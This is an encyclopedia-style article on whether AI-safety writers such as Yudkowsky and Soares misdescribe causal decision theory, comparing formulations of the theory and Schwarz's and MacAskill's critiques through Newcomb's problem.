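# Charges that AI-safety writing misrepresents causal decision theory

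## Causal decision theory, its critics in AI safety, and the complaint against them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what will follow from her choice. According to most theories in the field, she should choose the act with the largest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome (its "utility") by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act, then adds up the products. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o), where a is an act and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The theories differ over what "if" means here, because there is more than one way to suppose that one has done something.

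Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that the rational act is the one with the best expected causal consequences. Philosophers including Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis, Brian Skyrms and James Joyce developed it from the late 1970s on, and it is the most popular theory in the field today. Its older rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), goes back to Richard Jeffrey and holds that the rational act is the one the agent would be most glad to learn they had done.

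A third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), comes from outside academic philosophy. It is the best-known replacement proposed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and writers on the internet forum LessWrong, who hold that CDT and EDT both fail. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable AI systems aligned with human interests. At least one philosopher who works on decision theory, Wolfgang Schwarz, has answered that these critics misdescribe CDT.

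### Newcomb's problem

Nearly all of the dispute involves one puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast the agent's choice and left. The predictor put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted one-boxing.

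A causal decision theorist reasons that the money is already in place, so her choice can't change what is in the opaque box. She therefore uses the same probability p that the box is full for both options. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor will usually have foreseen this, so she will usually get only $1,000. Causal decision theorists know this. Schwarz calls it standard lore in the field that in some situations an agent would be better off irrational, and he gives a version of Newcomb's problem as an example.

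An evidential decision theorist judges each choice by the payoff she would expect if she learned that she had made it. If she learned that she had one-boxed, she would be 99% confident of a full box, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 here.) If she learned that she had two-boxed, she would be only 1% confident of a full box, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and she therefore takes one box.

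A functional decision theorist gets the same two totals by different reasoning. She agrees that no signal runs back in time from her hand to the box. But the predictor reached 99% accuracy by modelling how she reasons, so in effect the same decision function runs twice, once in her and once in the predictor's model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If we imagine one giving a different answer, we should imagine the other giving it too. They call this link "subjunctive dependence". The functional decision theorist therefore asks what would follow if her decision procedure output "one-box", lets the prediction vary along with her act, and takes one box.

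Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion case to distinguish FDT from EDT. They imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. On the standard reading of EDT, the agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under CDT she smokes, because smoking does not affect her health. She also smokes under FDT, because the lesion is not a model of her reasoning and so her decision has no influence on whether she has it. Yudkowsky and Soares go on to call the example badly confused and recommend that philosophers drop it, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence.

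Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it requires reasoning with counterpossibles, which are conditionals with an impossible "if" clause. What a function yields for a given input is a matter of mathematics, so to suppose that it had yielded something else is to suppose an impossibility. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason with such conditionals. Yudkowsky and Soares also contend that causal decision theorists make impossible suppositions too, and this claim about CDT drew the sharpest protest.

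### The accused texts

Most of the case against CDT appears in five works, written over ten years for rather different readers. The oldest is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a long manuscript self-published by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI. He and Soares later credited the manuscript with an early argument that one can consistently one-box and smoke. The argument depends on the promises a CDT agent would be willing to bind herself to in advance.

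In 2014 Nate Soares, also at MIRI, wrote three posts for his own blog and for LessWrong. In the first, *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, he explained that some outsiders to whom he had presented MIRI's technical agenda had not seen what decision theory had to do with it, and that he wanted to show why a powerful intelligence built on CDT would soon rewrite itself to use something else. In *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, the predictor is an alien who has played the game thousands of times without a mistake. Soares made his boldest claim in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, where he argued that most problems people face in real life are Newcomblike, because other people generally know something about how we decide. The posts are popular pieces, and in the version on his own blog he calls CDT the standard theory in economics, statistics and narrow AI, which is looser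 than a specialist would put it. Statisticians do estimate what a treatment causes, but their methods for doing so don't include a rule about how to choose.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* for researchers in artificial intelligence. It began as a MIRI technical report in 2014 and extends a paper for the 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence. They ask whether anyone can state, completely enough to formalise it, a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent within it and identifies the agent's best action. Designers could then build systems that approximate this procedure. Because they want something a machine could in principle compute, they formalise CDT with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their first objection, which comes before any puzzle about predictors, is that CDT is underspecified,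 since it is not obvious how to draw a graph in which the agent's action is a single node when the agent is really a mass of transistors.

*Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality*, which appeared online in 2017 and in revised form in 2018, is aimed at philosophers. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares offer functional decision theory (FDT) as a candidate for the correct account of rational choice. They formally define FDT, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, and compare them across nine dilemmas. Most of the later argument has been about this paper.

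The last of the five, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), is the only one to have appeared in a leading philosophy journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*. Levinstein and Soares describe EDT and CDT as the leading contenders, say that both face counterexamples, and present FDT as solving both sets at once. Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher, but he apparently has not adopted FDT. A critic who had counted him as the only academic decision theorist to do so later corrected himself.

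Any verdict on these charges should consider the audience. A blog post for newcomers does not need four formulations of CDT, but readers of a paper that sets out to replace the theory can reasonably expect it to present the theory's strongest version.

### The complainants

The most direct charge of misdescription is Schwarz's, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 post on his blog. A philosophy journal had asked him to referee Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and he recommended that the editors accept a resubmission after major revisions. The paper had already been through one round and, in his view, still had serious problems, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz does not normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their account has struggled to gain acceptance among philosophers. He also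 wanted to explain why he thinks the account is wrong, which he called a separate point.

Schwarz's separation is worth keeping, because most of his post is about FDT. He finds its recommendations "insane" in cases such as blackmail, where the agent refuses to pay even a trivial sum to avoid ruin. He doubts that anyone can make sense of its impossible suppositions and complains that earlier proposals like it go unmentioned. These objections could all be right even if everything said about CDT were accurate. His accusations about the treatment of rival theories are mainly in the last of his six numbered complaints, where he calls the criticism of CDT and EDT largely "unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". The central one concerns a sentence in which Yudkowsky and Soares describe what causal decision theorists ask us to imagine in Newcomb's problem: the agent's "physical action changing while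 holding fixed the behavior of the agent's decision function". Schwarz responds, "Who says that?" He writes that when he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he considers a situation in which her decision function outputs one-boxing.

Schwarz read a manuscript that may differ from the public version. He quotes a sentence claiming that FDT "performs at least as well as CDT and EDT (and often better)" in all fair dilemmas. The corresponding passage in the 2018 revision states only that FDT "does appear to be superior". The sentence about the decision function, however, appears word for word in the public version, so a reader can test the main accusation without the manuscript. His remarks about what the paper leaves out are less reliable, since authors add footnotes and references between drafts.

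The moral philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) for LessWrong after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested a quick way to explore the disagreement between the forum and academics. MacAskill apologised that the note was sloppier than a philosophy paper and short of references, said he was not much of a decision theorist, and asked readers to take the effort as a mark of respect. Like Schwarz, he writes mostly about FDT itself, which he thinks gives bizarre advice and leaves too much undetermined.

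MacAskill objects to the standard by which CDT is compared with FDT. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act the right one, from a decision procedure, the method an agent does best to use. In chess, checkmate settles who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb about openings and the value of rooks. CDT and EDT, he argues, are criteria of rightness for single acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask which theory would earn an agent the most if she followed it over her lifetime, which is a question about decision procedures. He therefore says FDT is "not playing the same game" and finds it odd to treat the three as rivals. This is a serious objection to the comparison, but unlike Schwarz, MacAskill does not claim that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to CDT something its defenders would disown. Abram Demski, a decision theorist in MIRI's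 circle, replied beneath the note that FDT was meant as an umbrella term and that some of the vagueness was deliberate.

The most recent of the three critics is a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), he recommends both earlier critiques and reproduces Schwarz's "Who says that?" paragraph almost in full. He supports it with a short argument that a causal decision theorist never has to imagine initial conditions that guarantee one act followed by a different act. His post therefore endorses the charge but adds little independent examination of the text. He also reports that virtually all the analytic philosophers who sympathise with the rationalists (the community around LessWrong) complain of their philosophical errors, above all in decision theory. He names only MacAskill and Schwarz, so the broader claim rests on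 his own impression, though he is well placed to form one.

### What a charge of misrepresentation can mean

Such complaints tend to conflate several faults that require different evidence. Four of these faults matter here, and a text can have one without the others.

The most serious charge is false attribution, where a writer credits causal decision theorists with a claim or a way of reasoning that they do not accept. Schwarz's question about the decision function is a charge of this kind. To settle such a charge, one has to compare the disputed sentence with what Lewis, Joyce or Skyrms wrote. A causal decision theorist's dislike of the description is not enough to establish the charge, since a critic may fairly draw out a consequence that the theory's defenders had not noticed. But the critic should then argue that it is a consequence, and not present it as the defenders' stated view.

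A writer can also describe one version of a theory correctly but omit better ones. Schwarz objects that many detailed formulations of CDT exist and that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss only Pearl's, which he considers comparatively sketchy. In a footnote to the public version, they offer a partial reply, acknowledging that graphs are not the only way to formalise CDT but claiming that any formulation which treats the act as causally independent of the prediction will lead to the same conclusions. Where that claim holds, the omission is a lapse of scholarship that leaves the argument intact, but it seriously weakens any objection to CDT that a more careful formulation escapes.

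Another complaint is that critics leave out known replies. Presenting a puzzle as damaging to CDT without mentioning that the theory's defenders have already published responses misleads readers about the state of the debate. Schwarz says something close to this about Dicing with Death, a case that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised against CDT and to which Schwarz has a response. A charge like this needs to name the missing reply and show that it was available at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares do address at least one reply, the standard defence that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They cite Joyce for it and try to rebut it.

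The remaining fault is to report a disputed verdict as an agreed error. Schwarz denies that CDT and EDT are "commonly agreed to be faulty", and adds that he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he would call problematic. Any critic may assert that CDT gets a case wrong, but it is a fault to imply that the profession has conceded it. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein avoid the fault when they discuss this case, because they report, with citations, that many decision theorists consider defection rational before they call it incorrect. Yudkowsky and Soares are less consistent in *Functional Decision Theory*. They begin by acknowledging "substantial disagreement" over which of the two standard theories is better,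 but later in the same opening section they promise to show that the failings of CDT are "more serious than is generally supposed", as though everyone already supposed that it had some.

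## Which version of causal decision theory is under attack

Schwarz complains that, of the many formulations of CDT, Yudkowsky and Soares "only mention" Pearl's. This is the easiest of his accusations to check, because the text is public. It is harder to decide whether the omission matters, because that depends on how much the formulations differ, and causal decision theorists disagree about this.

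### The main formulations

In the formulas below, P is the agent's credence (her degree of belief), V is the value she places on something, and A is an act open to her.

Gibbard and Harper (1978) and Robert Stalnaker took counterfactual conditionals as basic, that is, sentences of the form "if I did A, O would result". Their formula sums over outcomes O:

EU(A) = Σ P(if I did A, O would result) × V(O)

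The formula works only if there is always a fact about which outcome would result. Gallow shows this in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* with a terrible bet, a $100 ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose nothing settles how the coin would land if the agent bought the ticket. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, so she gives each zero credence, and by the formula buying the ticket is worth exactly as much as declining it.

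Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, offered a version that avoids this. He took as basic the dependency hypothesis, K, a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present options. She can't influence which K is true, and usually she doesn't know. His formula sums over the hypotheses:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Here V(A and K) is the value she would expect if she learned that she had done A and that K was true. Within each hypothesis, she reasons as an evidential decision theorist would. But she weights each hypothesis by her present credence in it, whichever act she is evaluating, so she does not rate an act more highly for being good evidence that a favourable hypothesis is true.

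Skyrms used the same formula with a different account of K. He distrusted counterfactuals because he found them ambiguous. Instead, he took as basic the causally relevant factors that the agent cannot influence when she decides. Those factors, together with her act, fix the chances of the outcomes.

Jordan Howard Sobel used a conditional of his own, which he called "causal" or "practical". Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, gives the simple form of his formula, which sums over complete possible worlds w:

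EU(A) = Σ P(A ⇒ w) × V(w)

"A ⇒ w" is true if w is the actual world and would remain so if the agent did A, or if w is not actual but would come about as a causal consequence of A. Where chance is involved, Sobel replaced the conditional with a "tendency", the chance that w would be the case if she did A. Schwarz thinks the causal clause doesn't help. If it excludes any worlds that an ordinary counterfactual would allow, the weights for an act add up to less than 1 and its expected utility moves towards zero. If it excludes none, Sobel's theory is the same as that of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper.

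Joyce (1999) took an act of supposition as basic. He writes P(w \ A), with a backslash, for how likely w would be if the agent did A:

EU(A) = Σ P(w \ A) × V(w)

One way to calculate this is by "imaging", in which the agent moves her credence in each world where she doesn't do A to the world or worlds that would have been actual if she had. Joyce wanted a theory that would work even where there is no fact about the chances. Gallow reports that Joyce's example was the chance that a child you never had would have become a dentist.

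The remaining family takes interventions on a causal graph as basic. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed it in 1994, and Pearl and Christopher Hitchcock (2016) endorsed it, according to Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. Everyone, on this proposal, should use Jeffrey's evidential formula, but a causal decision theorist should apply it to interventions:

EU(A) = Σ P(O given do(A)) × V(O)

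The expression do(A) means setting the act to A and removing the arrows that run to it from its usual causes. Meek and Glymour concluded that CDT and EDT use the same norm of rational choice and disagree only over whether to treat the agent's act as an intervention.

### Newcomb's problem in each version

Let q be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. In Gibbard and Harper's version, she evaluates one-boxing using her credence in "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000". They count a state as causally independent of a choice when it would hold under both options or under neither, a definition Dorst quotes in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. The contents of the box meet that condition, so her credence in the conditional is q. One-boxing is therefore worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, as in the causal reasoning described earlier.

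Lewis's version has two relevant dependency hypotheses. In the first, the box is full, so one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,001,000. In the second, the box is empty, so one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000. The agent gives these hypotheses credences of q and 1 − q, and the totals are the same as before. The calculation is also the same in Skyrms's version, because the box's contents are a factor outside her influence.

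Joyce's version needs one more step and shows most clearly how causal supposition differs from learning. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to choose either option and the predictor is right 99% of the time, so q is 0.5.

| Possibility | Her credence now | Supposing causally that she one-boxes | Learning that she one-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, box full | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
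| One-boxes, box empty | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Two-boxes, box full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxes, box empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent supposes causally that she one-boxes, she moves the probability of each two-boxing possibility to the one-boxing possibility with the same contents in the box, so the probability that the box is full doesn't change. With Joyce's figures, this makes one-boxing worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she instead learns that she one-boxes, she discards the two-boxing possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest, which raises her credence in a full box to 0.99.

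An interventionist reaches the same totals by cutting the arrow from the agent's disposition to her choice, which leaves the probability of a full box at q. The value of q may depend on what she expects to do. If she is almost certain that she will two-box, q is about 0.01, so one-boxing is worth about $10,000 and two-boxing about $11,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in every version and for every q.

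### Where the versions part

Lewis's and Sobel's formulas disagree in some cases, such as when an agent thinks she has advance news of how a chance process will turn out. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, considers an agent who is sure that a gamble has a 50% chance of paying off and yet has a hunch that it will. Lewis's formula includes the hunch, because V(A and K) depends on what she would believe on learning that she had gambled. Sobel's formula counts only the 50% chance. The gamble could therefore be her best option by Lewis's formula and a poor one by Sobel's.

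Lewis had set such cases aside, and explained why in a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz. In his example, you know that spending everything you have on armour would greatly improve your chances of surviving tomorrow's battle, but would leave you a pauper if you lived. You also have trustworthy news from the future that you will survive, but not whether you bought the armour. Lewis had "no idea" whether buying it would be rational. Rabinowicz conceded that he should not have described the theories as conflicting in such cases, since Lewis never meant his theory to give guidance in them.

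Deterministic worlds raise further problems. Schwarz describes a case from Cian Dorr (2016) in which Frank has devoted his life to defending a true theory of the deterministic laws of nature. He would hate to have spent his life on a falsehood. He is fairly sure that he won't give $1,000 to charity today, although he would quite like to. According to Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Frank had donated, the past would have been the same and the laws slightly different. Gibbard and Harper's formula then implies that Frank should keep his money, because if he donated, he would have devoted his life to a mistake. A formula restricted to causal consequences, like Sobel's, avoids this, since donating would not cause the laws to be false. But the restriction gives the wrong result in other cases. If Frank wants to speak the truth, the restricted formula leaves out that wish, because the truth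 of his words is not a causal consequence of saying them. Dorr keeps Gibbard and Harper's formula and rejects Lewis's account of counterfactuals.

Schwarz has three objections to the interventionist version. One is that an intervention, in the technical sense, requires a cause of the act that is independent of its other causes, and there may be no such cause. Suppose that the agent's disposition fully determines her choice in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor errs only because of imperfect evidence about that disposition. Then nobody can intervene on the choice, but the agent still has to choose. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks they have a will that is independent of prior causes.

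Even where interventions exist, they may be the wrong events for evaluating a choice. If random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes made her take one box, they would count as interventions. But she has no control over them, and it would be wrong to judge one-boxing by what is likely when they occur.

The remaining objection, which Schwarz takes from Reuben Stern (2017), is that an agent who conditions on an intervention can be misled by her own uncertainty. Suppose she knows that an intervention has no effect on a good outcome, but isn't sure how likely either is. She gives equal credence to a hypothesis on which both have a 90% chance and one on which both have a 10% chance, so her credence in the good outcome is 0.5. If she conditions on the intervention, she becomes 90% confident of the first hypothesis, and her credence in the good outcome rises to 0.9 × 0.9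 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she followed the interventionist formula, she would act on this spurious correlation, which is the mistake CDT is meant to prevent.

Stern's remedy was to combine interventions with Lewis's formula, using causal models as the dependency hypotheses:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(O given do(A) and K) × V(O)]

The outer sum runs over causal models and the inner one over outcomes. Schwarz replies that the interventions are now unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem the agent can use one model in which the box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty, and two-boxing comes out better whether or not she treats her act as an intervention. Without the interventions, the theory is more or less that of Lewis and Skyrms.

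These objections apply only partly to Yudkowsky and Soares. Carl, the imaginary agent who follows their equation for CDT, changes the act in his model, updates whatever is causally downstream of it, and leaves every other variable alone. He doesn't condition on the news that an intervention has occurred. His procedure is close to Joyce's causal supposition and doesn't require his muscles to misfire. However, Carl starts with a single causal graph that he never doubts, whereas Lewis's formula allows for an agent who is unsure what depends on what. Schwarz is right to call the version sketchy in that respect.

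Wolfgang Spohn departs from the rest on Newcomb's problem itself. In his 2012 *Synthese* article, subtitled "Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box", he asks the agent to use a model in which her own beliefs, desires and intentions appear as causes of her act, and he argues that one-boxing can then be rational on causal grounds. Few causal decision theorists have followed him, and two-boxing remains the standard causal verdict. Still, his article shows that the claim "CDT two-boxes" depends on how most people model the problem as well as on the theory.

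### What Yudkowsky and Soares actually cite

"Only mention" is wrong as a description of the public text. Yudkowsky and Soares take their general formula for expected utility from Gibbard and Harper, crediting them by name. In their version, each theory interprets the formula's conditional differently. EDT uses ordinary conditional probability, while CDT and FDT use two different kinds of counterfactual. This is a slightly odd use of the formula, since Gibbard and Harper meant it as a statement of causal decision theory. Whether FDT then counts as a form of CDT is partly a question about words, which a later section discusses. Yudkowsky and Soares also use Joyce's representation theorem and discuss his later work on agents who can't settle on a choice. They acknowledge "some debate" about how to represent causal structure, going back at least to Lewis in 1973.

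The charge is stronger if it concerns the versions of causal decision theory that they set out and use. They cite Lewis's 1981 article for the difference between conditionals and counterfactuals, for his complaint that evidential decision theorists "manage the news", and for the argument that Newcomb's problem punishes rational agents, but they leave out his formula, which is the centre of the article. They cite Skyrms's "Causal Decision Theory" only on how an EDT agent can expect to suffer from learning more. Sobel, Stalnaker, Meek, Glymour and Hitchcock are absent from the reference list. They cite Spohn's article among works with "ideas reminiscent of FDT", but don't mention that he presents his view as causal decision theory. This omission is the hardest to excuse, because a causal theory that one-boxes would compete directly with FDT.

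The paper defines CDT using Pearl's approach, which it describes as "perhaps the most complete account" and among the easiest to formalise. Schwarz calls the same theory comparatively sketchy. Both descriptions can be fair. Pearl worked out in great detail how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, which the philosophers mostly left alone, but he said much less than Lewis or Joyce about what makes a choice rational. Schwarz was reading a manuscript, so his "only mention" may have been accurate at the time. The public version mentions several formulations, though it uses only Pearl's.

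Yudkowsky and Soares's informal statement of CDT is also loose. They say CDT corresponds to the question "Which physical act of mine causes the best outcome?" Gallow explains what is wrong with such slogans using a case from Brian Hedden (2023). You want a window broken, and I have already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, which takes some effort, it will knock mine aside and break the window itself. Your throw would cause the outcome you want, but a causal decision theorist would advise against it, because she cares about what you can influence, and the window will break whatever you do. However, Gallow also notes that Lewis and Skyrms open their own articles with the same slip, and he thinks the slogan does little harm outside such cases. It would be unfair to hold it against Yudkowsky and Soares.

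### Whether the omission matters

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the complaint in the footnote mentioned earlier, where they claim that other formulations would lead to the same conclusions. Lewis had given them some support decades before, when he held that the versions of CDT "have more in common than meets the eye" and that causal decision theorists share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis and formulation. That idea is roughly that an agent should weigh her options by what she can influence and ignore what she can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* expresses it in terms of probability, treating the probability of a state if one performs an act as a causal probability rather than an ordinary conditional one.

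Not everyone agreed with Lewis that the versions of causal decision theory differ little. Brad Armendt counted four versions and thought them very alike in spirit but different in philosophically significant ways. Rabinowicz, as a young man, thought Lewis was too willing to reconcile them. Gallow largely agrees with Lewis and makes the claim more precise by giving the conditions under which the formulas must agree. Gibbard and Harper's formula matches Lewis's if there is always a fact about which outcome would result, each outcome combines an act with a state of the world, and outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Sobel's and Joyce's formulas match Lewis's if there are always definite chances that would hold under each act, the imaged probabilities equal those chances, and the agent has no inside information about the future.

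Newcomb's problem satisfies all of these conditions. The money is in place, each choice would yield a definite sum, and the predictor relied on past evidence, not news of the future. The prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins also satisfies them if the agent's act has no causal effect on her twin's. So the footnote is right about the central examples, and quoting Lewis's formula would not have changed what Yudkowsky and Soares say CDT recommends in them. Spohn's theory is not a counterexample to the footnote as worded, because the footnote covers only formulations that keep the independence relations in their graphs. But a causal decision theorist might dispute that condition, and Yudkowsky and Soares should have argued for it.

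The choice of version matters more for Soares and Fallenstein's complaint that CDT is underspecified because it is unclear how to make the agent's action a single node. That complaint applies to versions that use causal graphs. Lewis's formula uses only acts and dependency hypotheses, so the complaint as stated doesn't apply to it. A milder complaint does, because anyone programming Lewis's theory would still have to specify which acts are available and which dependency hypotheses to consider, and the formula supplies neither. Ignoring the difference between the versions therefore exaggerates a real difficulty.

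Two further arguments depend on details that the versions handle differently. The first is that CDT agents reason about impossible situations, and whether they do depends on what exactly an agent supposes when she supposes an act. The second is that CDT fails when each choice makes the alternative look better, and some causal decision theorists reply by changing how the agent deliberates. Showing that every version recommends taking both boxes is not enough to settle either argument.

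Schwarz's position also has a weakness. He says that CDT gives no problematic verdict when "properly spelled out", but in another post, *Why would you do that?*, he is unsure what to hold fixed when supposing an act, even though he is happy with CDT in general and thinks two-boxing is clearly right. Frank's case shows that the answer can change a verdict. It is reasonable to expect critics to say which version of CDT they mean, but not to refute the properly spelled-out theory before its defenders have agreed on what it is.

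### The dispute over Joyce's theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares also use Joyce's representation theorem to support FDT. A representation theorem proves that any agent whose preferences (and perhaps beliefs) obey certain basic rules will act as if she were maximising expected utility. Such theorems are a large part of the case for standard decision theories, because they don't depend on intuitions about cases like Newcomb's problem. Joyce's theorem applies to both evidential and causal theories. He held that these theories agree about how to value prospects and differ over "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the perspective is a free parameter, that FDT merely sets it differently, and that FDT therefore "meets the constraints of Joyce's representation theorem", but they do not go through those constraints.

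Schwarz doubts that FDT meets the theorem's conditions, and says that it breaks the first two in Joyce's statement of it. One requires the agent's probabilities to be coherent when she supposes an act. An FDT agent has to suppose that her decision function yields an output that it mathematically can't yield. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, some of which entails that the supposition is false. She is then certain of some premises but not of what follows from them, which no ordinary probability function allows.

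The other condition is that when the agent supposes an act, she must suppose that she performs it. Joyce's causal theory meets this condition automatically, since imaging on A puts all the probability on worlds where she does A. Schwarz says FDT fails it in cases like blackmail, and figures in Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper support him. In their example, a blackmailer has a program that will do the agent $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. Fiona, their model FDT agent, has received the blackmail letter. She supposes that her decision function outputs "refuse" and finds that she would then be blackmailed only 0.09% of the time, for an average loss of $900. She refuses because this is less than $1,000. But on that supposition, the probability that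 she is refusing a blackmailer is 0.0009, and Joyce's theorem requires it to be 1.

Another of their footnotes, which Schwarz doesn't discuss, contains a possible answer to this. In their preferred form of FDT, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. She can have the policy "refuse if blackmailed" even in worlds where no letter arrives. If the options are policies, then supposing a policy does make it certain, so the second condition holds. But the equation they print, which they say meets Joyce's constraints, is about single acts.

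The coherence problem is harder to solve. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a hypothetical is a tool for weighing options, not a belief, and that it may be a very simplified picture of the world. One could defend them on this basis, since a graph that includes a node for the function's output but omits the arithmetic that determines it does give ordinary probabilities. But someone would then have to show that Joyce's axioms still make sense for an agent whose suppositions omit logical connections she knows about, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't attempt this. Until someone shows it, Joyce's theorem can't be used to support FDT. They concede that their equation rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's, chiefly because nobody knows how to construct the graph it needs. Schwarz says he would not have minded much if they had offered no theorem.

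## Whether causal decision theory reasons about impossible situations

Nearly all the versions of CDT described so far have the agent take both boxes, but they differ over what she supposes when she supposes that she takes only one. This difference matters for the sentence by Yudkowsky and Soares that made Schwarz ask "Who says that?". They wrote it in reply to the dominance argument, that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. They claim that when a causal decision theorist asks us to imagine the agent's act changing while the prediction stays the same, she is asking us to imagine the act changing while the behaviour of the agent's decision function stays the same. They compare this to handing someone a working calculator that is adding 6288 and 1048 and asking him to imagine it showing 3159, although the sum is still 7336.

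Schwarz quotes only the part about the decision function. The part he omits is accurate, because causal decision theorists normally hold the prediction fixed. The part he quotes is an inference from the part he omits, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite no causal decision theorist who accepts that inference.

The inference fails for the predictor in their own statement of Newcomb's problem, who is wrong 1% of the time. If the predictor predicted two-boxing and the agent takes one box, the agent's decision function may have output one-boxing and the predictor may have made a mistake. The situation is impossible only if three conditions hold together: the function outputs two-boxing, the agent's body does whatever the function outputs, and the agent takes one box. Any two of these are compatible. In the calculator example, the stipulation that the calculator works corresponds to the second condition.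 Schwarz's reply also includes that condition, since the scenario he calls impossible is one where the agent has "complete control" over her behaviour.

Schwarz's own reading is open to a challenge, because "your decision function" is ambiguous. If the phrase names a particular mathematical function, its output for a given input could not have been different, just as the sum of 6288 and 1048 could not have been. Schwarz needs the phrase to mean whatever function the agent happens to compute. The output could then have been different, because she could have computed another function. He suggests something similar for FDT, where the agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. This is an ordinary supposition about a possible person.

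Yudkowsky and Soares considered building FDT on the supposition that the agent uses a different decision function. They rejected this because the predictor has modelled the function the agent really uses, so supposing a different one would leave the prediction unchanged, and FDT requires the prediction to change with the act. But a causal decision theorist wants the prediction held fixed. She can suppose that she computes a different function without supposing any false mathematics, and their reason for rejecting the idea doesn't count against her.

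### The graph and the two equations

The accusation looks strongest when the situation is drawn as a causal graph. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares give Fiona, their FDT agent, one node stands for the output of her decision function, with arrows to her act and to the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and the act and the contents together determine the payoff. Carl, the CDT agent, has a graph of the same shape, but its top node is his predisposition to take one box or two.

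Their equations differ mainly in which node the agent changes:

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V given do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V given do(F = a))

V is the value of the payoff, E is the agent's expectation, and x is what she has observed. F is the node for the output of her decision function, given her beliefs, her graph and x.

Suppose Carl uses Fiona's graph but keeps the CDT equation, and he is 98% sure his function outputs two-boxing. The box is then full with probability 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0296. To evaluate one-boxing, he sets the act to one-boxing and cuts the arrow from the function to the act. He then updates only the payoff, since nothing else is downstream of the act. The function is upstream, so he remains 98% sure that it outputs two-boxing, and the probability of a full box stays at 0.0296. The expected payoff is $29,600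 for one-boxing and $30,600 for two-boxing. Fiona sets the function's output instead, so the act and the prediction change together, and one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff.

With this graph, Carl does imagine his act changing while his function's output stays the same. This isn't impossible, because he has cut the arrow through which the function controlled the act, and so no longer assumes that his body must obey the function. Bodies can fail to carry out decisions, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this themselves, since Fiona expects her body to follow her function only "almost surely".

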